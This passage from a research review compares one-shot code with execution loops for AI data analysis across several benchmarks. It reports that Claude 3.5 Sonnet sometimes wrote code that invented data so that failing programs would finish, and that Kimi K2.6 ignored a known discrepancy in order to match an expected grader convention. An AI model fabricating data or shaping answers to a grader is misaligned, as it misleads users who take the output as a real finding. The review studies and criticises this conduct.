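Here s is the probability of picking a correct answer when at least one of the k is correct. A perfect selector reaches Pass@k, and a random pick gives accuracy p. Selecting with the answer key is a form of oracle feedback, so a loop's single answer should never be compared with the Pass@k of one-shot code. For the same reason, the best of several submissions from a loop should not be compared with one script. Each side should submit one answer, chosen without the answer key.

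### A simple accounting model

The size of the gain also depends on the mistakes the model makes in one shot. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. One-shot answers are correct with probability a, visibly wrong with probability v and silently wrong with probability u, and the three add up to 1. The loop repairs a share r of the visible errors and a share q of the silent ones, and it breaks a share b of the correct answers. The change in accuracy is then:

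```
gain = vr + uq - ab
```

Consider the same loop with two models. In both cases r is 0.6, q is 0.05 and b is 0.02.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in one shot (a) | 50% | 80% |
| Visibly wrong (v) | 30% | 4% |
| Silently wrong (u) | 20% | 16% |
| Gained from visible errors (vr) | 18.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Gained from silent errors (uq) | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |
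| Lost from correct answers (ab) | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |
| Total gain | 18.0 points | 1.6 points |

The loop is equally good at repairs in both columns, but the stronger model has few visible errors left to repair. Even if the loop fixed all of them, the stronger model would gain only 3.2 points. It also has more correct answers that the loop could break. If b, the share of correct answers the loop breaks, rose from 2% to 4%, the stronger model's gain would disappear, while the weaker model's would last until b reached 38%. A gain measured on a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence of the gain on a current one.

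Accuracy also doesn't measure how the loop changes the kind of failure. In the weaker model's case, 12% of all answers start as visible errors that the loop fails to repair. Some of these will still crash, but others will end as code that runs and returns a wrong number. If all of them did, silently wrong answers would rise from 20% to 32% even as accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. This is worse for users, who can see that a script has crashed but may not notice a wrong number, and the formula doesn't account for it.

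The formula also leaves out the time and computation the loop uses. It treats every answer as right or wrong, so it can't represent a correct number with an unsupported conclusion. It uses one repair rate for all visible errors, though a misspelled column name is much easier to fix than a misunderstood file format. It also assumes that the loop starts from the script the model would have written in one shot, whereas many agents look at the data before they write any analysis. To estimate r, q and b, a researcher would have to save the first script, let the loop continue from it, and grade both versions.

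### Three comparisons from outside data analysis

Three comparisons from 2026 put parts of this into practice. None involves data analysis, so their designs matter more here than their scores.

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) separated knowledge from execution. PHITS simulates how radiation travels through matter, and public examples of its input language are rare. In the hardest part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 had to write a complete input file from a plain-language description. The researchers ran each file and compared the simulated results with a reference. They also built a catalog of the program's rules to go with its manual.

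| Method | Solved (of 86) | Reasoning effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, no documentation | 0 | medium | $0.01 |
| One-shot, manual | 28 | medium | $0.18 |
| One-shot, manual and catalog | 49 | medium | $0.20 |
| Custom agent, manual and catalog | 57 | medium, highest for repairs | $0.13 |
| Codex, manual and catalog | 63 | highest | $0.82 |

Codex appears to add 73 points over the no-documentation baseline, but it adds 16 over one-shot generation with the same documents, and the custom agent adds 9. These gains reflect both execution and reasoning effort. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of the one-shot version, it solved 52 tasks, which reduces the gains to about 13 and 6 points. One Codex run costs as much as four one-shot attempts, but the researchers report no best-of-4 result. Every figure comes from a single run.

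The failures fit the accounting model well. The documented one-shot version failed 37 tasks, and the custom agent failed 29. With the loop, visible failures, which produced no valid run, fell from 23 to 4, but silent failures, which ran but gave wrong results, rose from 14 to 25. The agent also failed 4 (8%) of the 49 tasks that one-shot generation had solved. Ji and Boriskina traced these 4 failures to repairs that changed a correct part of the file while addressing an unrelated warning.

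*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) includes the best-of-k control that PHITSBench lacks. A constraint model describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, so that a solver can search for a good solution. GPT 5.6 Sol had to rewrite such models so that the solver would find better solutions within a minute. As an agent, it tested its rewrites on three training examples, repaired faulty rewrites until it had five valid versions, and submitted one. For best-of-5, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote five versions independently, and the harness tested them in the same way and picked the best one without showing GPT 5.6 Sol any test results.

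Single-shot rewrites beat the original on 64 of 150 test cases. Best-of-5 did so on 101 and the agent on 102.8, averaged over ten runs. The difference of 1.8 is far smaller than the agent's standard deviation of 6.4. Nearly all of the agent's advantage over a single shot came from testing several candidates and keeping the best, rather than from reading the results and repairing the code.

The single-shot figure somewhat understates what single-shot generation can do. The one rewrite was invalid for 4 of the 15 problems, which lost 40 test cases. If those problems had gone as well as the others, the total would have been about 87. The comparison also matches the number of candidates but not token use. The agent used a median of 402,000 tokens per run, probably far more than five single prompts would. Both points weaken the case for the loop.

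Selection also has limits. Best-of-10 improved 110 cases and best-of-20 improved 106, but a selector that knew the test results could have improved 128 with the same twenty candidates. Constraint models are also unusually easy to check, because the harness can insert each new solution into the original model and test whether it breaks a rule. An analyst who asks why sales fell has no comparable check, so best-of-5 would probably do less well there. The loop would lose the same check, and we can't tell from the experiment which method's results would decline more.

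*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) uses one program for both conditions. A setting switches it between one-shot generation and a retry loop, so the model, sandbox and tests stay the same. On 30 textbook programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher with up to two retries than with one-shot generation, using an average of 507 tokens per problem instead of 389. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0 to 23.3 points, and the p-value is 0.083. The retries also relied on the tests that produced the final score, as they did in Verma's experiment.

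Thirty problems are too few to tell whether a difference of this size is due to chance. If a problem counts as solved when most of its trials succeed, the whole 10-point gap comes from three problems that only the loop solved. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would make all three favor the same method a quarter of the time. Averaging the success rates of all the problems gives a smaller gap of 7.4 points.

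If a loop fixes 15% of the answers and breaks 5%, for a true gain of 10 points, the standard formula for paired comparisons gives about 150 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For the stronger model in the accounting example, with its gain of 1.6 points, the number is about 1,500. These figures assume that the loop continues from the saved one-shot script. If each condition starts afresh, chance adds a lot of noise and more questions are needed. In the SQL study by Khoeurn and colleagues, about 20% of the tasks changed from right to wrong or the reverse between two runs of the same system, although its overall score moved by only about 2 points. They ran every condition three times and averaged the results for each task before comparing conditions.

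## What the loop improves most: working code, data preparation and statistics

When the same model does data analysis with and without an execution loop, the clearest difference is that more of its programs run with the loop. It also gets more answers right, but this gain is much smaller. Most of this evidence dates from 2024, when one-shot generation was still a standard baseline, and comes from models far weaker than today's.

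### More programs run than give a right answer

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks built from the code and data of 44 published papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology. It borrows the method of the 2023 self-debugging paper, which was written by a different team. One task is to use motion-sensor readings to determine when a sleeper fell asleep and woke up. Another is to calculate the percentage of deforested land near roads in the Brazilian state of Rondônia. The model has to write a complete Python program, and a separate script checks whether the program's output reproduces the original result closely enough.

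The models worked under three conditions:

- Direct prompting, which is one-shot generation.
- Self-debug, a plain execution loop that ends early if the model writes the same program twice in a row.
- OpenHands CodeAct, a general coding agent with a Python interpreter, a command line and a web browser.

The prompt always included the folder structure and a preview of the data, so direct prompting resembles the profiled one-shot condition from the previous section. The test is fairer than most because of this and because the loop got no feedback from the scoring script.

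The headline scores are harder to use. Chen and colleagues ran every task three times and kept the best run, which requires the answer key, so these success rates are really Pass@3. By that measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.7% of the tasks with direct prompting at $0.017 per task, 21.6% with OpenHands at $0.958, and 32.4% with self-debug at $0.057. The appendix gives averages over the three runs, which are closer to what a user gets from a single attempt. In percentages of the 102 tasks:

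| Model | One-shot: runs | One-shot: solved | Self-debug: runs | Self-debug: solved | OpenHands: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2 | 3.6 | 67.3 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.0 | 3.6 | 67.0 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.6 | 10.1 | 70.3 | 16.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 7.5 | 71.2 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0 | 11.8 | 84.0 | 22.9 | 14.1 |
| o1-preview | 56.2 | 23.9 | 84.6 | 27.1 | not tested |

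A program "runs" if it finishes without an error and saves its output under the right file name. Self-debug raised the share of Claude's programs that ran by 48 percentage points, but raised the share that solved the task by only 11. The share of its programs that ran but failed the task rose from 24% to 61%. For the other models, this share was 19 to 35% with one-shot generation and 54 to 60% with self-debug. Not all of these failures are silent errors in the strict sense, since some tasks ask for a figure or a predictive model, and the result may have fallen short of the required quality.

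Some failures are worse than a crash. Chen and colleagues read 50 of Claude's failed self-debug runs and found that in 30 the main problem was a program that ran but did the wrong thing. When the real data would not load, Claude sometimes wrote code that made up data so that the program could finish. When it could not build the type of neural network the task called for, it substituted a simpler one that fitted the data poorly. A scientist would notice a crash but might well mistake output computed from invented data for a finding.

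For most of these models, the rise in solved tasks apparently does not come from extra attempts, unlike in Verma's programming experiment. Three one-shot attempts by Claude cost about $0.05, and a single self-debug run costs $0.07. Even with the answer key to pick the best of the three, one-shot generation solved 17.7% of the tasks, while self-debug solved 22.9% in one attempt. Self-debug also did better for the two Llama models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o, but for them three one-shot attempts cost only a third to 70% as much as one self-debug run, so the comparison somewhat favors the loop.

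The answer is different for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. Three one-shot attempts cost about as much as one self-debug run, roughly $0.70. Self-debug solved 27.1% of the tasks, while best-of-3 would solve 34.3% with a perfect selector and 23.9% with a random one. To match the loop, a selector would have to pick a correct program in 79% of the cases where at least one of the three is correct, and a random pick already does so in 70%. Running the three programs and discarding the ones that crash might close much of that gap. The loop's gain over a single one-shot attempt is 3.2 points, or about three tasks.

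Some runs also included expert notes, such as definitions, formulas and examples of how to use a specialized library. For Claude, the notes added 4.9 points to both one-shot generation and self-debug, and self-debug added 11.1 points with or without the notes, so information and execution seem to have helped independently. But with the notes, o1-preview's one-shot score fell from 23.9% to 18.3%, while its self-debug score hardly changed. Chen and colleagues explain that the notes steer models toward unfamiliar libraries, whose functions they then call incorrectly or invent. Error messages expose that kind of mistake, so self-debug added 9.5 points to o1-preview's score with the notes and only 3.2 without them.

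Human raters also graded Claude's self-debug programs stage by stage, without seeing whether each program had succeeded. Nearly all the successful programs got full marks for loading the data, while a quarter of the failed ones got less than half. For processing the data, most failed programs scored between 20 and 50 out of 100. The two groups did not differ in how they formatted and saved their output. Preparing the data was still a major obstacle after the loop. The raters did not grade any one-shot programs, so we can't tell from their scores how much the loop had improved data preparation.

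### Why a simple loop can beat a larger harness

All five models tested with both OpenHands and self-debug solved fewer tasks with OpenHands, although it included everything self-debug offered and more. For Claude, OpenHands also cost 17 times as much as self-debug. The two Llama models and Mistral Large 2 did slightly worse with OpenHands than with one-shot generation, and OpenHands cost more than fifty times as much.

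Much of the trouble came from the special commands that a model uses to edit its program in OpenHands. In 23 of 50 failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, Claude struggled with these commands, especially in longer programs, and repeated the same failing edit round after round. Self-debug avoids this problem because the model rewrites the whole program instead of using editing commands. GPT-4o coped better with OpenHands than the other models, and it was the only one that used the browser to look up more about the experts' notes. When given those notes, it solved slightly more tasks in OpenHands than with self-debug (16.7% against 15.0%).

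A year later, *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with Data Interpreter, a harness that organizes an analysis as a graph of subtasks. On the public questions of InfiAgent-DABench, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 81.3% in a plain ReAct loop and 67.7% in Data Interpreter, while Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 75.3% to 62.3%. Only the small Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B did better in Data Interpreter, rising from 15.1% to 54.1%. An imposed workflow may help a model that can't organize its own rounds but hinder one that can. Qiao and colleagues also failed to reproduce the 94.93% reported for Data Interpreter with GPT-4o, the high score mentioned earlier, so that number deserves little weight.

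Newer models have had far more training with coding tools and may now rarely have trouble with edit commands. The choice of harness still seems to matter, though, since Claude Opus 4.7's AgentDS scores differed widely between the three harnesses.

### Choosing among programs that run

If most failures are programs that run and do the wrong thing, more debugging will not fix many of them. The model needs some way to tell a better running program from a worse one. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *SciNav*, built a system around this problem:

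1. The model writes five different plans and a program for each.
2. The harness runs the programs, and the model gets up to three rounds to debug one that fails.
3. The model compares the programs in pairs and says which is better. The system keeps the top two.
4. The model picks one thing to improve in a surviving program and rewrites it. The new version joins the comparison.
5. After ten steps of debugging and improvement, the system submits the program that ranks highest.

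The system does not use the benchmark's scoring script at any point. On ScienceAgentBench, it did a little better than self-debug with each model. These are averages over repeated runs:

| Model | Self-debug: runs | Self-debug: solved | Self-debug: cost | SciNav: runs | SciNav: solved | SciNav: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 71.2% | 14.7% | $0.06 | 66.0% | 16.1% | $0.51 |
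| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 67.0% | 15.0% | $0.03 | 69.9% | 18.6% | $0.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.3% | 22.5% | $0.07 | 72.5% | 25.5% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 18.6% | $0.02 | 67.6% | 19.6% | $0.30 |

Fewer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs ran under SciNav than under self-debug, probably because SciNav allowed three rounds of debugging and self-debug allowed ten, but more solved the task. Among programs that ran, the share that solved the task rose from 27% with self-debug to 35% with SciNav. In the earlier test, self-debug lowered this share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33% to 27%.

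The gains are small, though, at one to four tasks out of 102, and SciNav costs 9 to 14 times as much as self-debug. Zhang and Sun do not say what self-debug could achieve on the same budget. The earlier ScienceAgentBench results give a hint for the May version of GPT-4o. Three self-debug runs cost a third as much as one SciNav run, and at least one of the three was right on 22.6% of the tasks. A selector that picked a correct run on 71% of those tasks would match SciNav's 16.1%, and random selection would pick one on 65%.

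Zhang and Sun also varied how the system chooses which programs to develop. With random choices, the November GPT-4o solved 15.2% of the tasks, about the same as self-debug's 15.0%. Having the model score each program separately raised this to 16.2%, and having it compare programs in pairs raised it to 18.6%. A rubric written from the reference solution raised it to 21.1%, but such a rubric is oracle feedback. The benefit of the larger search seems to have depended entirely on the judgments that guided it.

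In a smaller test, revising programs that already ran helped more than generating more initial programs. On about 40 tasks, going from one initial program to five raised the success rate from 40.5% to 45.2%, and adding the improvement step raised it to 57.1%. This is some of the better evidence that a model can improve an analysis once the code runs without crashing. However, the test favors SciNav because it included only tasks that SciNav or another agent had already solved at least once.

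The gains were larger on DA-Code, the broad set of data science tasks on which DS-STAR had barely beaten an older agent. On a sample of 100 tasks, SciNav with GPT-4o scored 13 points higher than self-debug on average and 23 points higher on hard tasks. The difference was 29 points for both data manipulation and statistical analysis but close to zero for data wrangling, a similar category, so the results for single categories may depend heavily on which tasks were sampled. Both systems are loops, so these gains are in addition to any gain self-debug made over one-shot generation, which Zhang and Sun did not measure on DA-Code.

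### Choosing variables and a statistical model

ScienceAgentBench mostly tells the model what to compute, while BLADE, the benchmark of 12 research questions introduced earlier, leaves that open. One of its questions is whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An analyst might account for how physically imposing a player is, measure this by body mass index, compute the index from the height and weight columns, and choose a regression model. Gu and colleagues compare each of these decisions with those that a group of experts accepted as justifiable.

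They tested each model in one turn and as a ReAct agent in a notebook, and scored it on two quantities. Precision is the share of an average run's decisions that match one of the experts'. Coverage is the share of the experts' decisions that appear at least once in ten runs. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)
```

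Suppose the experts accept ten decisions. One model makes four decisions per run, three of them acceptable, and repeats the same four every time. Its precision is 75%, its coverage is 30%, and its F1 is 43%. Another model gets only two of four right in each run but varies them, so that ten runs turn up five of the experts' ten. Its precision and coverage are both 50%, and so is its F1. The second model scores higher, although a user who runs it once gets a worse analysis. (These numbers are invented.)

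| Model | One turn (95% interval) | Notebook agent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.5 (28.7 to 32.2) | 37.2 (34.7 to 39.7) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.1 (38.0 to 42.1) | 40.8 (38.2 to 42.9) |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 (40.2 to 43.2) | 44.8 (43.0 to 46.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.1 (39.6 to 42.5) | 40.1 (38.3 to 41.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9 (42.6 to 44.9) | 43.1 (41.4 to 44.8) |

The loop clearly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the five, and probably helped GPT-4o. The other three showed no real change. Gu and colleagues report that agents had consistently higher coverage, so a flat or lower F1 suggests that precision fell for Claude and Gemini. Exploring the data may have made these models' analyses more varied but not better.

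A run that crashes counts as zero matches, so a model can also gain on this measure just by fixing its code. That can't account for much of GPT-4o's improvement, because 96% of its one-turn analyses already ran without crashing. Its three-point gain probably reflects a better understanding of what the columns contained.

In BLADE, the agent submits its variables, data transformations and statistical model, but it is not asked to interpret the fitted model's results. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that interpretation is hard to score cleanly because it may depend on the analyst's view of the problem.

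### Models that have to learn to use a loop

*InfiAgent-DABench* showed that models differ in how well they recover from errors. Qiao and colleagues show how much of that ability comes from training. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 solve synthetic data questions in a loop, three times each, and kept a question only if the three answers agreed. They trained small models, called DataMind, on the 11,707 remaining sessions, then trained them further by rewarding correct answers in their own attempts.

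Before this training, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B scored 15.1% on InfiAgent-DABench in a plain ReAct loop. Afterward it scored 77.3%, close to GPT-5's 78.2% in the same loop. An execution loop is therefore of little use to a model that lacks the skills to work in one. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 71.2% to 80.3%. Most of the smaller model's gain came from imitating the recorded sessions, which raised its average over three benchmarks from 11.3% to 62.5%. The practice stage added another 5.6 points.

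The same experiments allow a rough comparison with one-shot generation. OmniSQL, a model built on the same Qwen base and trained on 2.5 million examples, reads a database's structure and writes a complete SQL query in one response. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 57.1% correctly, while DataMind, which could run queries and look at the results, answered 59.4%. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 58.8% and 62.2%. The models' training data differ too much to attribute these gaps of two or three points to the loop, but the scores show that a specialized model can come close without one. OmniSQL did far worse outside its specialty, scoring 26.5% on InfiAgent-DABench.

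QRData, a set of 411 questions with data sheets from textbooks, online courses and research papers, requires more statistical judgment. *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (2024) introduced it and tested one-shot programs (program-of-thoughts), ReAct agents and code interpreters. The best result was GPT-4's 58%. In *Causal Agent based on Large Language Model*, Han, Kuang and colleagues (2024) gave a ReAct agent ready-made functions for causal analysis and reported a result 6% above the previous best. The older agents could also run code, so the gain came from supplying the method.

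More recent models in a plain loop have not scored much higher than GPT-4. Qiao and colleagues measured 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 60.5% for Qwen-2.5-72B and 62.0% for the larger DataMind model. Their grading may differ from the original paper's, so a gap of a few points means little. But DeepSeek-V3.1 got 75.7% of the questions right in at least one of three attempts, which means it often missed questions it was able to answer. It could run code in every attempt, so execution was evidently not enough to settle which answer was right.

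### Accuracy of p-values and test decisions

Many analyses end in a hypothesis test. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and usually rejects the assumption of no effect when the value is below 0.05. A test that doesn't suit the data will still return a precise p-value, but that value is unreliable.

Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, measured how often agents get statistical analyses right. Their benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a question, a dataset and a description of the data, but no method. The agent explores the data and runs its tests in the statistical language R over several rounds, then reports a p-value and a decision. The answer keys come from rerunning the original analyses.

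The lenient score counts only the decision. The strict score also requires the p-value to be close to the reference, on a scale that reflects the strength of the evidence:

```
z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 - p/2)
strict = correct decision, and |z(reported p) - z(reference p)| < 0.5
```

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96. If the reference is 0.03, the strict score accepts anything from about 0.008 up to 0.05. These are the percentages for a single attempt:

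| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: strict | Hard: decision | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

The decision column overstates every model's ability, because random guessing between the two possible decisions would be right half the time. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 made the right decision 58% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases its p-value was far from the reference. The strict score can understate ability, because a sound alternative test can fall outside the accepted range. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several procedures may be defensible for the same question.

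The two Fisher-R1 models are the Qwen models trained on multi-turn R sessions in two stages. They first learned from 3,851 example sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through simulated datasets in a fixed order. It looked at the data, examined distributions and missing values, checked the assumptions of the candidate test, ran the analysis and then drew a conclusion. The models then practiced on simulated tasks, with 90% of the reward for an accurate p-value and 10% for the right decision. The two stages worked best together. Training on the examples alone lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's decision score on easy tasks from 61.4% to 51.6%, while practice alone raised it to 81.6% and both stages raised it to 87.0%.

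All the models on P-Bench worked in a loop, so these results measure how well a model uses a loop rather than what the loop adds to one-shot code. They are still informative about which errors go away. Miao and colleagues traced one run of the 7-billion-parameter model on every task, before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by the strict score | 124 | 212 |
| Failed for operational reasons | 185 | 36 |
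| Chose the wrong method | 50 | 29 |

Most of the improvement came from analyses that now ran to completion. Some came from better statistics. For example, the number of correct rank correlations rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. The trained model solved 118 tasks that the original had failed, but the total solved rose by only 88, so it must have failed 30 tasks that the original had solved.

Of the 213 tasks that the trained model still failed, 78 involved a wrongly specified model or study design and 65 involved bad data that it mishandled. Miao and colleagues found no case where the model analyzed the right rows with the right specification but got the p-value wrong. The strict score was 23% on datasets where the researchers had planted problems such as outliers, and 57% on clean ones.

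Larger models also make this kind of mistake. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumor is associated with the tumor's purity. It identified a few extreme points that dominated the data, but still fitted an ordinary straight line and reported a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which limits the pull of extreme values, found none. Another round of the same loop would not necessarily have helped, because GPT-5.4 had already identified the extreme points from the observation.

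### The gains by part of the analysis

| Part | Measured gain from a loop over one-shot code | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the data | None of these benchmarks tests it, because the files come with the task | |
| Preparing the data and computing the result | 28 to 48 points more programs that run, 3 to 11 points more solved tasks | Six models from 2024 |
| Choosing a method | 7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 for GPT-4o, no clear change for three others | Five models from 2023 and 2024 |
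| Stating what the result means | Not scored | |

Preparation and computation share a table row because ScienceAgentBench scores the finished program, which can crash or go wrong in either part. The trained Fisher-R1 model's remaining errors suggest that the loop affects the two differently. Computation is correct once the model has chosen the data rows and the specification, but many preparation mistakes remain no matter how many times the code runs successfully.

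The figures in the table can't be assumed to hold for current models. Stronger models have fewer crashes to repair, and o1-preview already gained less from the loop than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recent studies such as SciNav and Fisher-R1 compare different loops but don't include a one-shot condition for their newest models. The AgentDS test of Claude Opus 4.7 includes one but doesn't isolate the loop's contribution, so it can't provide a 2026 figure for the table.

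## What the loop improves less: causal claims and conclusions

*DISCOVERYBENCH* (2024) grades the sentence that tells the user what the analysis found, whereas most of the benchmarks described so far grade a number, an output file or a choice of statistical model. Its 264 main tasks come from published research in six fields, including sociology, biology and economics. The model gets one or more datasets, descriptions of their columns and a question, such as how socioeconomic status affects women's chances of completing a college degree compared with men's. It has to answer in words. The researchers compare its answer with a reference finding they derived from the same data, usually by reproducing the original paper's analysis.

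### Grading a finding stated in words

GPT-4 does the grading. It splits the model's finding and the reference finding into simple claims, each with a context (the cases it covers), a set of variables and a relationship between them. It then pairs up the claims whose contexts match. The result is the hypothesis matching score:

```
score = F1(contexts) × average over matched pairs of
        [F1(variables) × relationship]
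```

The relationship scores 100 if it matches the reference, 50 if it is correct but too broad, and 0 otherwise. F1 combines precision and coverage as in BLADE.

Suppose the reference finding is that a product's popularity rises with age among men under 20 and falls with age among people over 40. An answer that contains only the first half has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half on contexts, so its F1 is 0.67 and its score is 67. If it links popularity to age among men under 20 without giving the direction, the score drops to 33. If none of its contexts match, the score is 0, even if it names the right variables.

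These are the average scores on the main tasks:

| System | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without the data | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen | 15.5 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| ReAct | 15.4 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| DataVoyager | 15.4 | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| Reflexion with oracle feedback | 24.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 |

CodeGen writes all its code at once, but it isn't quite one-shot generation, because the model needs the output to interpret the result and receives it before writing a finding. For conclusions, the practical comparison is therefore between one round of running code and several.

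By this measure, the extra rounds made almost no difference. ReAct could keep writing and running code, and DataVoyager added a planner and a critic, yet with GPT-4o they and CodeGen all scored within 0.1 points of each other. On a further set of synthetic tasks, GPT-4o did worse with the more elaborate systems, scoring 14.1 with CodeGen, 11.6 with ReAct and 5.7 with DataVoyager. *DISCOVERYBENCH* gives no margins of error, and the 239 tasks in its main test set are based on only 144 distinct findings, so a gap of one or two points means little. A large benefit from the extra rounds would probably still have been visible.

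The Reflexion row can't be compared directly with the others, because the model gets up to three attempts and sees its score against the reference finding after each one. The model can tell from the score that a plausible answer is wrong and that it should keep working, but not which part of the finding is wrong. There was no control in which the model tried three times without seeing its score, so part of the 9-point gain for GPT-4o may come from the extra attempts.

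Low scores on this benchmark don't always indicate poor interpretation. The best system without oracle feedback scored 55% on tasks that involve correlation analysis and 0% on those that involve spatial analysis or ecological modeling, where the method itself is hard to choose and carry out. Missing background knowledge was another obstacle, and further rounds on the same files would not have supplied it. Adding archaeology hints to the tasks from that field raised DataVoyager's score with the GPT-4 preview from 9.9% to 17.5%.

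Llama 3 scored almost as well by guessing from the question and the dataset description as it did by analyzing the data. Some of its apparent findings may therefore have been plausible guesses or memories of published results.

### Three levels of causal question

In the eight-patient example, no script could determine whether the patients had chosen their own treatment. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives the model this kind of information in a story that comes with the data. The story describes which variables affect which others and which ones nobody measured. The researchers generate both from a known causal model, so they can compute the right answer exactly.

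Their questions follow a hierarchy devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association: do treated patients have higher scores than untreated ones?
- Intervention: how much would the average score change if everyone received the treatment instead of no one?
- Counterfactual: how much lower would the treated patients have scored if they had not been treated?

The data alone can answer the first question. The other two also require assumptions about what causes what, and sometimes the available variables aren't enough to answer them, however large the sample is. The effect is then called non-identifiable, and the right response is to decline to give a number.

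Leban and colleagues ran twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. The models worked in a loop with a command line. The table gives the percentage of right answers for eight of them on questions scored as right or wrong, including whether to decline:

| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | Intervention, hard exam | Counterfactual, hard exam |
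|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 92.2 | 100 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 88.1 | 73.5 | 83.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 98.0 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 54.8 | 74.1 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 100 | 45.2 | 90.4 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 37.1 | 70.6 | 41.3 | 53.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 | 35.7 | 86.3 | 51.8 | 74.4 |

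The reported percentages imply that the perfect scores in the association column come from only two questions, so they are less impressive than they look. But the other association tasks require a numerical answer, and every model's typical error on those was close to zero.

The intervention scores on the realistic exam appear to rest on 14 questions, and for 11 of them the right response was to decline. Ten of the twelve models answered the other three correctly, so the wide spread in scores comes almost entirely from models that gave an answer when the data could not support one. Most models did better on counterfactual questions than on intervention questions, so difficulty doesn't simply rise with the level and depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the realistic exam are somewhat too low because its provider's safety filters blocked some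 tasks, which were counted as failures.

### Claiming an effect that the data cannot show

In one of the stories, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. Farms that irrigate therefore differ from farms that don't in a way that no adjustment can remove.

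The subsidy affects erosion only by changing whether farmers irrigate, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument. An instrument reveals at most the effect on farms whose decision depends on the subsidy, but the question was about the average effect on all farms. Most models answered that this average could be calculated anyway. Kimi K2.6 worked out the difference between the two effects and then ignored it, guessing that the grader would follow the usual convention. Claude Opus 4.8 derived one effect from the other by assuming a linear relationship that isn't in the story.

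Mistakes of this type made up 59% of the wrong judgments in the two exams. Another 19% were the reverse, where the model declined to estimate an effect that the data could show.

Models often make the mistake early. Leban and colleagues read transcripts from eight leading models and noted where the model first committed to a causal claim or a method in each one. In 61% of the 756 transcripts that ended in a wrong judgment, this first commitment already contained the error. The model had usually looked at the files by then, and it could run any amount of code afterward. More code was unlikely to help, because the reason to decline was in the story and no calculation on the data would have contradicted the claim.

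The exams have no one-shot condition, but the models differed a lot in how much they used the loop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly wrote one script and read its output, while others examined the data over many calls. On the realistic exam, GPT-5.5 ranked second (87.9%) and Claude Opus 4.8 fourth (83.3%) on questions that the story alone can answer. Both did much worse at estimating effects from badly measured variables. In the hardest measurement condition, their median errors were 1.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.21 to 0.48 for eight of the other ten models.

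This pattern is what we would expect if working through the data improved a model's numbers more than its judgment about what they can support. However, the comparison is between different models, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit the pattern well. It made the best judgments and had fairly small errors while using about 5,000 tokens per task on the realistic exam, compared with 236,000 for GLM 5.3.

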